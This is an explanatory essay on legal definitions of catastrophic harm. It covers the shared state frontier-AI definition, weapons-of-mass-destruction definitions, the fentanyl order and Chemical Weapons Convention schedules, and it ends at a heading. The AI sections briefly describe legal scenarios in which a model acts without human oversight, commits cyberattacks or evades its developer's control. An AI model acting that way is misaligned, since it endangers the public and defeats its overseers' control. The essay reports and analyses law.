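# Legal Definitions of Catastrophic AI Harm: How They Are Drawn, Contested, Gamed and Outgrown

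## What a legal definition of catastrophe contains and what it is used for

A legal definition of catastrophe is a provision in a statute, treaty or regulation that identifies harms so large, or so dangerous in kind, that they trigger special legal consequences. Governments have written such definitions for weapons of mass destruction, chemical arms, natural and nuclear disasters, the failure of large banks and, more recently, artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place duties on the companies training the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has done something similar in its AI Act. In each case, the duties depend on a definition of the harm that lawmakers fear. Lawmakers usually have to define the harm before anyone has seen it, which is a large part of why people argue over such definitions, look for ways around them, and sometimes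 find years later that the words no longer fit.

California, New York and Illinois share one definition almost word for word. California passed it first, in September 2025 (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the state amended in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, 2026). Illinois's version is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the shared template as a de facto national standard, since developers sell frontier models everywhere.

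In all three states a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model (or its storage, use or release of one) will materially contribute to either of two results. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

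1. gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

### The parts of the definition

The severity threshold consists of two figures, 50 people and $1 billion, and exceeding either is enough. A cyberattack that hurts nobody but destroys $2 billion of property meets the threshold, as does a poisoning that kills 60 people and damages no property. Deaths and serious injuries go into the same count, so the definition treats 51 people with serious burns the same as 51 deaths. It also treats 10,000 deaths the same as 51.

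The numbered items are the pathways, and harm that arises in any other way does not count, however large it is. Suppose a model helps to run a chemical plant, the operators watch it closely and follow its bad advice, and two hundred people die in an explosion. The accident falls outside the definition because nobody made a weapon, the model did not act unsupervised, and it never escaped anyone's control.

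The causal test is whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only cause, or even the main one, but the legislatures did not specify how much of a contribution is material, so a court would have to decide. The single-incident rule, which determines what harm can be counted together, leaves a similar gap because none of the three laws defines the word "incident" on its own. If an unsupervised model cheats 200,000 people out of $10,000 each, the total is $2 billion, but it is unclear whether that is one incident or 200,000.

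There are also exclusions. Information does not count if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count either, and harm from a model combined with other software is excluded if the model made no material contribution. California and New York also exclude any fall in the value of equity, so losses in a stock market crash do not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

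Unlike the rest, the coverage thresholds measure the model and the firm, not harm. A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It becomes a *frontier model* when its training takes more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. Training uses these operations to adjust the model's numerical parameters, so the total roughly indicates how much computing went into it. The threshold is a total count, not a number of operations per second. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A second coverage threshold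 limits the heavier duties to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Under these laws, the developer is the first to decide whether a given risk meets the definition. A large developer must set its own thresholds for the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, assess its models against them, and publish the framework it uses. The state attorney general can later sue over a missing document, an unreported incident, a misleading statement or a breach of the developer's own framework. Illinois adds an annual outside audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirements, which is not quite the same as checking whether it judged the danger correctly.

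### What a definition is for

The state AI laws use their definition to trigger duties to plan and report. Lawmakers have used definitions of catastrophe in at least four other ways. A definition can let a prosecutor seek a much heavier sentence by proving that the defendant used a weapon of mass destruction. It can give an official emergency power to issue orders that ordinary law would not allow. It can limit liability by capping or barring victims' claims. It can also release money, as when a disaster declaration opens a relief fund.

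Which mistakes in a definition matter most depends on how the definition is used. A planning law that covers a harmless case creates some unnecessary paperwork, but a criminal statute that does so can send someone to prison for years. For relief money, the worse mistake is usually a definition that is too narrow, which leaves people who have lost their homes ineligible for aid.

A threshold that suits one use can be wrong for another. A threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is defensible for planning, because it keeps attention on the largest harms. But if it also governed reporting, a developer whose model escaped its control and caused three deaths would not have to tell the state. The three legislatures avoided this by setting a separate threshold for incident reports. A loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury is a "critical safety incident", and the developer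 of a frontier model must report it. Developers have 15 days to do so in California and 72 hours in New York, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois also chose 72 hours. California's whistleblower protections are broader still, covering risks from a frontier developer's foundation models generally, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

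A lower threshold means more work for developers under a planning law, but more protection under a law that shields them from claims for critical harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a proposed liability shield, defines "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A company could therefore lobby for a high threshold in a planning bill and a low one in a liability shield without contradicting itself.

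### Four ways to specify a line

Lawmakers can draw a line with a number, a list or a general standard, or they can delegate the decision to someone else. The shared state definition uses all four methods.

A number, such as "more than 50 people", is easy to apply after an event. A law about risk has to be applied beforehand, which is much harder because casualties can only be forecast. A list tells developers which dangers to look for but misses whatever its drafters did not think of. General standards, like "foreseeable", "material" and "meaningful human oversight", can cover new situations, but nobody knows quite how far they extend until a court rules. Delegation lets someone with more information decide case by case, so the result depends on who that is. Letting developers set their own capability thresholds is delegation to the regulated party. New York also gives a new office in its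 Department of Financial Services the power to make rules implementing the law, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the coverage terms.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists usually call a precise command a rule and an open-ended one a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the best-known economic account of the choice between them, focuses on timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, but a court supplies much of the content of a standard afterwards.

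Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to investigate the subject and settle the details in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because everyone who wants to obey has to work out what a court would decide, or pay a lawyer to do it, and then the court has to do the work again. People are also more likely to follow a law when they can find out what it requires without much effort or expense.

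It follows that detail is worth its cost when a law will apply often. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, r and s the costs of consulting or applying each of them once, and n the number of times this happens. Leaving aside the difference in compliance, the rule is cheaper overall when

n × (s − r) > R − S.

If the detail costs an extra $1 million to work out and saves $10,000 on each occasion, it pays for itself after a hundred occasions.

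Because catastrophes are rare, Kaplow's argument seems to favor defining them with a standard, but some parts of the definition are applied more often than others. The states wrote a rule for deciding whether a model counts as a frontier model, which comes up with every large training run. They left a standard for deciding whether a model "materially contributed" to sixty deaths, which may come up once in a decade, or never. This pattern fits Kaplow's argument rather well, whether or not any drafter had it in mind.

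This argument is harder to apply to catastrophes. Standards work tolerably for ordinary accidents because there are many of them, so a court can decide one case and later drivers can learn from it. If the first case is the disaster the law was meant to prevent, the ruling comes too late to help much. Advance guidance is therefore worth more than the number of likely court cases would suggest. But lawmakers can write good detailed rules only about things they understand, and in 2025 nobody could be confident of knowing every way an AI model might kill fifty people. It seems to me an open question which consideration is stronger.

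*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its detail. This distinction shows that a familiar complaint about rules applies mainly to simple ones, namely that they are over-inclusive (they catch cases that their purpose does not require) and under-inclusive (they miss cases that it does). A lawmaker can write a detailed rule that fits its purpose closely, and a court can apply a standard crudely.

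The 10^26 threshold is a simple rule that errs in both directions. It covers a huge model with no dangerous abilities but misses a smaller one that is good at designing pathogens. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings (AGORA's copy) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. They accepted this gap because they did not want to burden smaller companies. Raising or lowering the number would reduce one error but increase the other. Reducing both would require a better measure of danger, which would be harder to devise and check.

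### Gaming and drift

Even a legal definition that fits well when it is enacted can fail later, because people adapt to it or circumstances change.

Gaming means arranging conduct, records or legal argument to fall on the favourable side of a line without changing the danger. A company might, for example, move its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with hardly any revenue to stay under the $500 million revenue threshold. The states anticipated this, so they count the revenue of affiliates. Standards such as "material" can also be gamed, mostly through argument, since they set no number to stay just below. A developer can insist that its model's contribution was not material, and it will generally know more about the model than the official on the other side.

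Drift requires no deliberate effort. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) uses the term for what happens when a policy stays in place while its context shifts and alters its effects. Its example is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. The paper uses "conversion" for cases in which people turn a law to a purpose beyond the original one. Congress aimed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 at business trusts, and corporations then persuaded federal courts to apply it to labour unions. The two processes often overlap, as *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) acknowledges. In a broad sense, "drift" covers both, since either way the same words come to apply to different things.

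Inflation can erode the $1 billion threshold in the state AI laws, as it can the minimum wage, because none of the three definitions adjusts for it. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, damage that costs $500 million to repair today will cost just over $1 billion in 24 years, so an incident half as destructive as the threshold requires today will count as a catastrophe. Inflation doesn't affect the threshold for the number of people harmed, so the dollar threshold will gradually become easier to meet by comparison.

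The usual remedy for drift is automatic adjustment. Galvin and Hacker list weak provision for it among the conditions that make drift likely, along with political polarization and many points at which opponents can block a change. People who benefit from drift only have to block updates, which is generally much easier than passing them. California requires a yearly review of the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois ask their agencies to recommend updates to the whole law, starting in 2028 and 2029. In all three states, only the legislature can change the fifty-person and billion-dollar thresholds, by passing a new act.

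## Weapons of mass destruction: from the 1948 United Nations definition to fentanyl

The first danger listed in the state AI laws is help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Diplomats at the United Nations chose the same four classes in 1948, when they defined "weapons of mass destruction". The phrase has since acquired dozens of official meanings. It includes a homemade bomb in a kitchen pot under one US statute but not under another, and in December 2025 President Donald Trump applied it to fentanyl.

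### A boundary between two commissions

Martin (2012), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, traces the phrase to a declaration on the atomic bomb that President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued on November 15, 1945. They wanted a UN commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, who had directed US military research during the war, claimed to have written the phrase and said it was meant to cover biological weapons too. The General Assembly repeated the wording in January 1946, and that December it added weapons that might later become adaptable to mass destruction.

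These were statements of aspiration, so their exact scope did not matter. It began to matter in February 1947, when the Security Council created a Commission for Conventional Armaments alongside the Atomic Energy Commission. The new commission could not discuss subjects assigned to the older one, and a U.S. State Department paper from that year stresses that the UN's resolutions kept the two sets of subjects apart. The conventional commission therefore had to define weapons of mass destruction to know what it could discuss.

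Franklin Lindsay, a US adviser, proposed a definition that didn't list specific weapons. According to TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*, it would have covered any device that could do as much damage as "a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". This is purely a severity threshold, and a vague one, since some earthquakes kill nobody and some plagues have killed millions. It would also have complicated the commission's division of labour. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly 100,000 people in a night, about as many as the great earthquake of 1923 had killed in the same region. By Lindsay's measure, incendiary bombs would arguably have been weapons of mass destruction, and the commission for conventional arms might have lost the authority to discuss bombers.

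The commission's final text, from August 1948, does not mention the plagues and floods. According to Martin, the definition covers "atomic explosive weapons", "radioactive material weapons", "lethal chemical and biological weapons", and future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or another weapon on the list.

The definition covers every weapon in the named classes, whatever its size, so a single mustard-gas shell is a weapon of mass destruction even if it could injure only a few soldiers. The amount of destruction matters only for weapons developed after 1948, so the definition leaves out incendiary bombs, which already existed, however many people they kill. Defining existing weapons by class was probably the right choice for a commission that wanted a clear boundary, because delegates could tell what class a weapon belonged to without agreeing on how many people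 it might kill.

The clause on future weapons was harder to use because it allowed a new weapon to be "comparable" to either an atomic bomb or a chemical shell. The weapon would have to destroy a city to meet the first standard, but would not have to do much more damage than a grenade to meet the second. The resolution also did not assign anyone to decide whether a new weapon qualified.

In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning new types of weapons of mass destruction before anyone built them. A weapon is easier to give up before armies have bought it and trained with it. Western governments replied that they could not verify a ban on weapons nobody could describe, and that it would be better to negotiate a separate treaty for each new type once someone had identified it. Both sides kept the 1948 wording, which the General Assembly reaffirmed in 1977. *New weapons of mass destruction*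 (1979), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, opens by crediting the 1948 commission with foresight in allowing for future inventions. But no general ban followed. Even radiological weapons, which the 1948 definition had named, never got a treaty of their own, although Washington and Moscow submitted a joint proposal for one in 1979.

### More than forty definitions

For most of the Cold War, "weapons of mass destruction" was mainly an arms control term, and its vagueness did little harm. The vagueness became a practical problem once US agencies had budgets and missions labeled "WMD". In January 2005 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld put US Strategic Command in charge of coordinating the military's work against such weapons, which required deciding what counted as one. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)*, found more than 40 definitions with some official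 or semi-official standing, and noted that the choice among them had clear bureaucratic implications.

Official usage mostly comes down to five ideas:

- nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (NBC);
- the same three plus radiological weapons, such as a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material (CBRN);
- all of these plus high explosives (CBRNE);
- CBRN weapons, but only those capable of causing mass casualties or great destruction;
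- anything with a sufficiently large effect, which can include a cyberattack.

Agencies have reason to care about the definition because it affects which work they can claim. In 2005 roadside bombs were killing US soldiers in Iraq every week, and the Pentagon had a separate task force working on them. A definition that included explosives would have given Strategic Command a claim to that work. The NBC definition would have left out dirty bombs, a major worry since the attacks of September 11, 2001. For the FBI, which investigates bombings inside the United States, a broad definition makes a backyard explosive a case for its weapons-of-mass-destruction specialists. A definition that includes cyberattacks gives a stake to agencies that have never dealt with NBC weapons.

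The Defense Department settled on a definition that covers only CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties" (Franklin 2019, *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*). The definition excludes the means of delivery where it is separable, so a warhead can be a weapon of mass destruction but the missile carrying it is not. An envelope containing enough ricin, a biological toxin, to kill one person would seem to fall outside this definition, but US prosecutors can treat it as a weapon of mass destruction.

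Treaties already depend on the phrase, which is one practical reason to stay close to the 1948 wording. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" into orbit, but does not define the term. If high explosives counted, the United States would have promised never to orbit a weapon with an ordinary explosive charge, but it has not read the treaty that way. A government can still define the term differently at home, and the United States does so in more than one way.

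### The criminal statute and the defense statute

Congress passed the main criminal provision, 18 U.S.C. 2332a, in 1994. The current U.S. Code defines a weapon of mass destruction there as any of four things:

1. a "destructive device", as another section of the criminal code defines it;
2. a weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure people with toxic chemicals or their precursors;
3. a weapon involving a biological agent, a toxin, or an organism that carries one;
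4. a weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life.

In the 1994 text, the chemical item was only "poison gas". Congress broadened it two years later to include precursors. The "destructive device" item has been in the definition throughout and is the broadest. It refers to 18 U.S.C. 921, which covers explosive and incendiary bombs, grenades, mines, certain rockets and similar devices. The definition does not require that the weapon be able to harm more than one person. The U.S. Code (2020) sets penalties of up to life imprisonment for using such a weapon, or for threatening, attempting or conspiring to use one, and up to death if somebody dies.

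The defense provision, 50 U.S.C. 2302, dates from September 1996 and is part of a law on preparing for attacks. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a weapon or device counts as a weapon of mass destruction if it is intended, or has the capability, to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" by releasing toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation. The list does not include explosives. The statute makes the number of people harmed part of the test, but it doesn't define "significant", so it is less exact than the "more than 50" in the state AI laws.

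The two provisions also differ over intention. For chemicals, a prosecutor has to show that someone designed or intended the weapon to kill or seriously injure. For emergency planning, it is enough that the weapon could do so. The difference fits each law's purpose. Congress wrote the defense law to help cities prepare for attacks that, unlike pipe bombs, were new to their fire and police departments, and a canister of nerve agent is just as dangerous to a paramedic whether or not anybody meant to open it. In a criminal trial, intention matters because it largely distinguishes murder from carelessness.

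### The Boston Marathon prosecution

On April 15, 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. The brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev had built them from pressure cookers filled with explosive powder and metal fragments. Tamerlan died four days later after a gunfight with police. Federal prosecutors charged Dzhokhar with crimes including using a weapon of mass destruction, which seemed odd to many people who associated the phrase with Hiroshima or Saddam Hussein.

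The charge was not difficult to prove under the statute. Section 921 excludes things that nobody designed or redesigned for use as a weapon, so an ordinary pressure cooker is not a destructive device. The brothers had redesigned theirs as explosive bombs, which the definition covers. Prosecutors also had to show that the defendant used the bombs without lawful authority, against people or property in the United States, with some connection to interstate commerce. The marathon easily met the last requirement because it draws runners and spectators from all over the country. Since people had died, the maximum sentence was death. The number of casualties mattered a great deal to the city and the jury, but the bombs would have met the definition even if they had hurt nobody.

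A federal jury had already convicted Timothy McVeigh under the same section in 1997 for the Oklahoma City truck bomb, which killed 168 people and fits the ordinary meaning of "weapon of mass destruction" much better than a pressure cooker does. Tsarnaev's jury convicted him on all 30 counts in 2015 and chose a death sentence. An appeals court overturned the sentence in 2020, and the Supreme Court restored it in 2022. The dispute was about jury selection and excluded evidence, not whether a pressure cooker could be a weapon of mass destruction.

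The bombs did not meet the defense statute's definition of a weapon of mass destruction because they released no poison, disease or radiation. The Treasury also never certified the attack as an act of terrorism for insurance purposes. The state AI laws similarly list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not explosives, so a model that gave a bomber expert help with a pressure cooker bomb would not fall under that part of the definition, however many people died.

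The label may not have made much difference to Tsarnaev, because prosecutors also charged him with destroying property by means of explosives, which can also carry a death sentence if someone is killed. The breadth of the definition matters more in small cases. A man who sets off a pipe bomb outside a closed shop at night and breaks the windows faces 5 to 20 years under the explosives statute, 18 U.S.C. 844(i), but could face life in prison under section 2332a. A prosecutor who can choose between those charges has strong leverage in plea negotiations, and it is no defence that the bomb was too small to cause mass destruction.

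### The fentanyl order

Congress stretched the phrase to cover small bombs in Section 2332a, but it did so publicly, in a statute that courts could read. On December 15, 2025, President Trump extended the phrase by executive order. *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), published in the Federal Register, designates "illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals" as weapons of mass destruction. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that hospitals use for severe pain and that traffickers sell as a powder or in counterfeit pills.

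Fentanyl is "illicit" under the order if someone makes it, distributes it, or possesses it with intent to distribute it in violation of the Controlled Substances Act. This definition is unusual for a weapon because the same drug is a medicine in a hospital but a weapon of mass destruction in a dealer's pocket. The order sets no minimum quantity, so one counterfeit pill is enough. It identifies precursors only as the core chemicals that create illicit fentanyl, "such as Piperidone", without listing them all.

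Axios' *Trump designates fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction* (2025) reported that the order classifies the drug as a chemical weapon. The order's text is slightly weaker, describing illicit fentanyl as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic".

#### What the order can change

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot amend a criminal statute, so the order did not change the meaning of section 2332a. To convict a trafficker under that section, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the fentanyl was a weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure. A dealer who sells pills knowing that some may be fatal is reckless and may well be guilty of a serious crime, but recklessness is not the same as intending to poison the buyers. Someone who blew fentanyl powder into an office ventilation system could easily meet the definition, but that was also true before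 the order.

The order does have practical effects within the government. It directs the Attorney General to pursue trafficking cases immediately and seek heavier sentences where appropriate, although judges decide whether to impose them. The military must add fentanyl to its directives for responding to chemical incidents at home. The Department of Homeland Security must use intelligence on weapons of mass destruction to find smuggling networks.

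The order's most contested instruction requires the Attorney General and the Secretary of War (the new title of the defense secretary) to determine whether the threat warrants lending military resources, including troops and equipment, to the Justice Department under 10 U.S.C. 282. Congress wrote that section for emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction that civilian agencies lack the expertise to handle, such as a nerve-gas device that must be disarmed. Police and drug agents handle fentanyl every day, so the ordinary trade seems unlikely to qualify. The order is subject to existing law by its own terms, and nobody can sue the government to enforce it.

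#### The case for it

The main argument for the designation is the number of deaths, which the order puts in the hundreds of thousands. The order also gives two milligrams as a lethal dose, which means a kilogram contains 500,000 lethal doses. Zeale's *Trump designates illicit fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction* reports that Trump said at the signing, "No bomb does what this is doing," and claimed that 200,000 to 300,000 people die every year. Official counts are far lower. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention provisionally counted about 48,000 deaths involving synthetic opioids, which are mostly fentanyl, in 2024, down from about 76,000 in 2023. The 2024 figure is still about sixteen times the number of people killed on September 11, 2001.

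The order also refers to the possibility of "concentrated, large-scale terror attacks", which has some basis. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The risk of an attack seems the better of the two arguments, because it is about using the drug as a weapon. But it supports a much narrower designation, covering only weaponized fentanyl, and section 2332a already covers that.

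The death toll shows that fentanyl is a public health disaster, but it is weaker evidence that fentanyl is a weapon. Smoking kills around 480,000 Americans a year by the CDC's estimate, and cigarettes are not considered weapons of mass destruction. The overdose figure also combines tens of thousands of separate deaths, most of them in different places on different days. The single-incident rule in the state AI laws is meant to prevent such deaths from being added together. If a model gave traffickers expert help in making fentanyl, a lawyer might cite the executive order to argue that the drug is a chemical weapon, but the scattered overdoses would still have trouble meeting the fifty-person threshold.

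#### Purpose and dilution

The simplest objection to the label is that traffickers generally want their customers to survive and come back. The objection has considerable legal support, because a chemical's purpose matters under both section 2332a and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The order's answer is that cartels use drug money to pay for armed conflict and assassinations. But that makes fentanyl a source of funds for violence, as oil and kidnapping have been for other armed groups, and it would be strange to call oil or kidnapping a weapon on those grounds.

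Other critics worried more about what the label would be used to justify. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025) warned of militarized policing and abusive military action, and argued that overdoses need a public health response. Beck's *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) pointed out that the order came during a campaign of military strikes on boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs from Venezuela. Yet according to PolitiFact, most fentanyl in the United States comes from Mexico, often made with Chinese precursors. An expert it interviewed thought the designation could serve as a "political hook for military action" but was hardly necessary, since presidents had already claimed very broad powers to use force. On that view, the order changed the politics more than the law, but the political change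 may still matter, because the US case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested heavily on the phrase "weapons of mass destruction".

Money is another possible motive. Filter's *Trump Designates Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction* describes the order as the result of at least seven years of federal efforts to tap funds for countering such weapons. In 2019 the head of the Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction suggested in a memo that the department treat fentanyl as one, and in 2022 a group of state attorneys general asked President Joe Biden to do the same. Chemical attacks in the United States are very rare, but an agency that gets the label attached to a common drug acquires a large and permanent mission. This comes close to gaming, as the previous section used the term, because the label gives access to money and powers without changing how dangerous the drug is.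 Some of those involved surely believed that the extra resources would save lives, and they may have been right.

Broadening the definition makes it harder to plan for the rarer weapons, because an analyst who spends the week tracing shipments of piperidone can't spend that time on nerve agents or stolen pathogens. With tens of thousands of overdose deaths a year, that could still be a sensible choice of priorities. But Congress could have made that choice openly by giving drug enforcement more money, without changing the meaning of a phrase used in treaties, criminal trials and emergency plans.

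## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a general purpose test backed by lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the fentanyl order, has to deal with chemicals that can be medicines, industrial raw materials or weapons. Governments began signing the treaty in 1993, it took effect in 1997, and 193 states belong to it. It combines a broad ban, which depends on what somebody intends to do with a chemical, with a set of lists, called schedules, that mainly determine what governments and companies must declare and open to inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the inspections.

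### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the treaty defines a toxic chemical as one that "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals". This includes bleach, weedkiller and most anaesthetics. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

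The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

1. peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
2. protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks;
3. military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel;
4. law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Chlorine is on none of the schedules, so whether it counts as a chemical weapon depends on its intended use. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Tonnes of chlorine stored for a city's water supply are not a chemical weapon, but the same gas is one when a militia loads it into barrels to drop on a town. OPCW investigators have found that chlorine was used as a weapon in several attacks during Syria's civil war.

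The condition about types and quantities matters because intentions are hard to observe. A defence laboratory may need a few grams of nerve agent to test protective suits. If inspectors found fifty tonnes, the stock would count as a weapon even if the government still claimed it was only for testing suits, because the quantity would not fit that purpose. The treaty sets no general numerical limit, so this part of the definition is a standard.

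Article II also covers munitions and equipment specifically designed for chemical attacks. It applies to the chemicals, munitions and equipment "together or separately", so a state cannot get around the ban by keeping its poison in one depot and its empty shells in another. The definition has no severity threshold, so even poison prepared to kill one person is a chemical weapon.

### What the schedules decide

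Inspectors could not investigate the intentions behind every factory's use of poisonous chemicals, so the schedules direct their attention to the chemicals that would be most useful for making weapons. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Chemicals* reproduces the guidelines for choosing these chemicals, which essentially compare each chemical's danger with its ordinary usefulness.

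| Schedule | Main criteria | When a site must declare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past development or use as a weapon, or a high risk of such use; little or no permitted use | At almost any quantity, though laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt |
| 2 | Significant risk, or importance in making a listed chemical; no large-scale commercial production | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
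| 3 | Past use as a weapon, or a risk of it, or importance in making a listed chemical; possible large-scale commercial production | Above 30 tonnes a year |

The guidelines are factors for governments to take into account, so putting a chemical on a schedule still takes judgment. A gas that killed soldiers in the First World War but is now used in huge quantities to make plastics belongs on Schedule 3 despite its history. Putting it on Schedule 1 would have disrupted a large industry to control a gas that any determined state could make anyway.

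According to UK government guidance (2025), the 1 kg figure for Schedule 2 applies only to the incapacitating agent BZ. The figure is 100 kg for the other toxic chemicals and 1 tonne for precursors, the ingredients for making toxic chemicals. Each figure is a tenth of the level at which the OPCW may inspect the site. The Schedule 3 figure applies to any single chemical. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical*, a company must add up the output of all the plants on one site.

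BIS's *Activities Involving Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals (UDOCs)*, a set of US Commerce Department regulations, requires a declaration from sites that make more than 200 metric tons a year of a broad class of industrial chemicals that are on no schedule. Inspectors want to know where these sites are because a factory that can make such chemicals could often switch to making more dangerous ones.

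A chemical missing from the lists is still illegal as a weapon because the definition of a toxic chemical in Article II does not depend on the lists. A government that invents a new poison and loads it into shells therefore breaks the treaty, even if no one else has heard of the poison. The definition mentions the lists only in a parenthesis, as a way of identifying chemicals "for the application of verification measures". Listing also has other effects, since the treaty restricts the production of Schedule 1 chemicals more tightly than that of others, and police cannot treat a chemical on any schedule as a riot control agent.

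### Salisbury and the first change to the lists

In March 2018 somebody in Salisbury, England, tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Skripal and his daughter fell gravely ill but survived. That June a man in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle, and his partner, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying some of its contents on her wrists. British authorities identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. Britain charged Russian intelligence officers with the attack on Skripal, and Russia denied involvement.

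The schedules did not include any Novichoks. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations. Naming them could have exposed intelligence sources and would have advertised a new kind of weapon to any state that wanted one. A whistleblower from the Soviet programme described the agents publicly in 2009, which weakened both reasons, but nobody updated the lists for another decade.

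The attack was still unlawful despite the omission, because murder is not a permitted purpose. The omission mattered more for a state that claimed to hold small amounts for research or protection. If the agents had been on Schedule 1, that state would generally have had to declare the laboratory and admit inspectors.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, the most restricted list, on October 16, 2018, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia responded on November 30 by proposing five groups. Two were narrower versions of the families in the joint proposal, and the third was a single additional Novichok. The fourth came from a different class of nerve agents, which the United States had studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The fifth consisted of chemicals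 that some published sources had described as possible Novichoks. Each side was in effect asking to list chemicals from the other's old research, probably deliberately.

The OPCW's Executive Council, which includes only some member states, recommended the joint proposal by consensus in January 2019. In February it declined to recommend Russia's proposal because members disagreed about whether the fifth group met the guidelines for Schedule 1. Russia then formally objected to the joint proposal, and both proposals went to the annual conference of all member states. Russia offered to merge the two, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused.

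The OPCW's technical staff had also concluded that the fifth group did not qualify, and in September Russia dropped it. McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* credits this with opening the way to agreement. On November 27, 2019, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), an eyewitness report, describes proceedings of a few seconds, ending with a single fall of the gavel and spontaneous applause. The new entries took effect on June 7, 2020.

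The Novichok entries left gaps. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that one entry listed a single agent but not the rest of its family, and that another family of Novichoks was missing. About ten weeks after the entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was not on any of the schedules.

*Chemical arms control and disarmament*, Jakob's survey of events in 2021, reports that 55 states joined a statement treating Navalny's poisoning as the use of a chemical weapon. The European Union had already imposed sanctions on six Russian officials. Russia rejected the finding that anyone had used a Novichok on its territory. Because the dispute was over what had happened to Navalny, the gap in the lists did not help Russia.

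### Why the lists stood still for two decades

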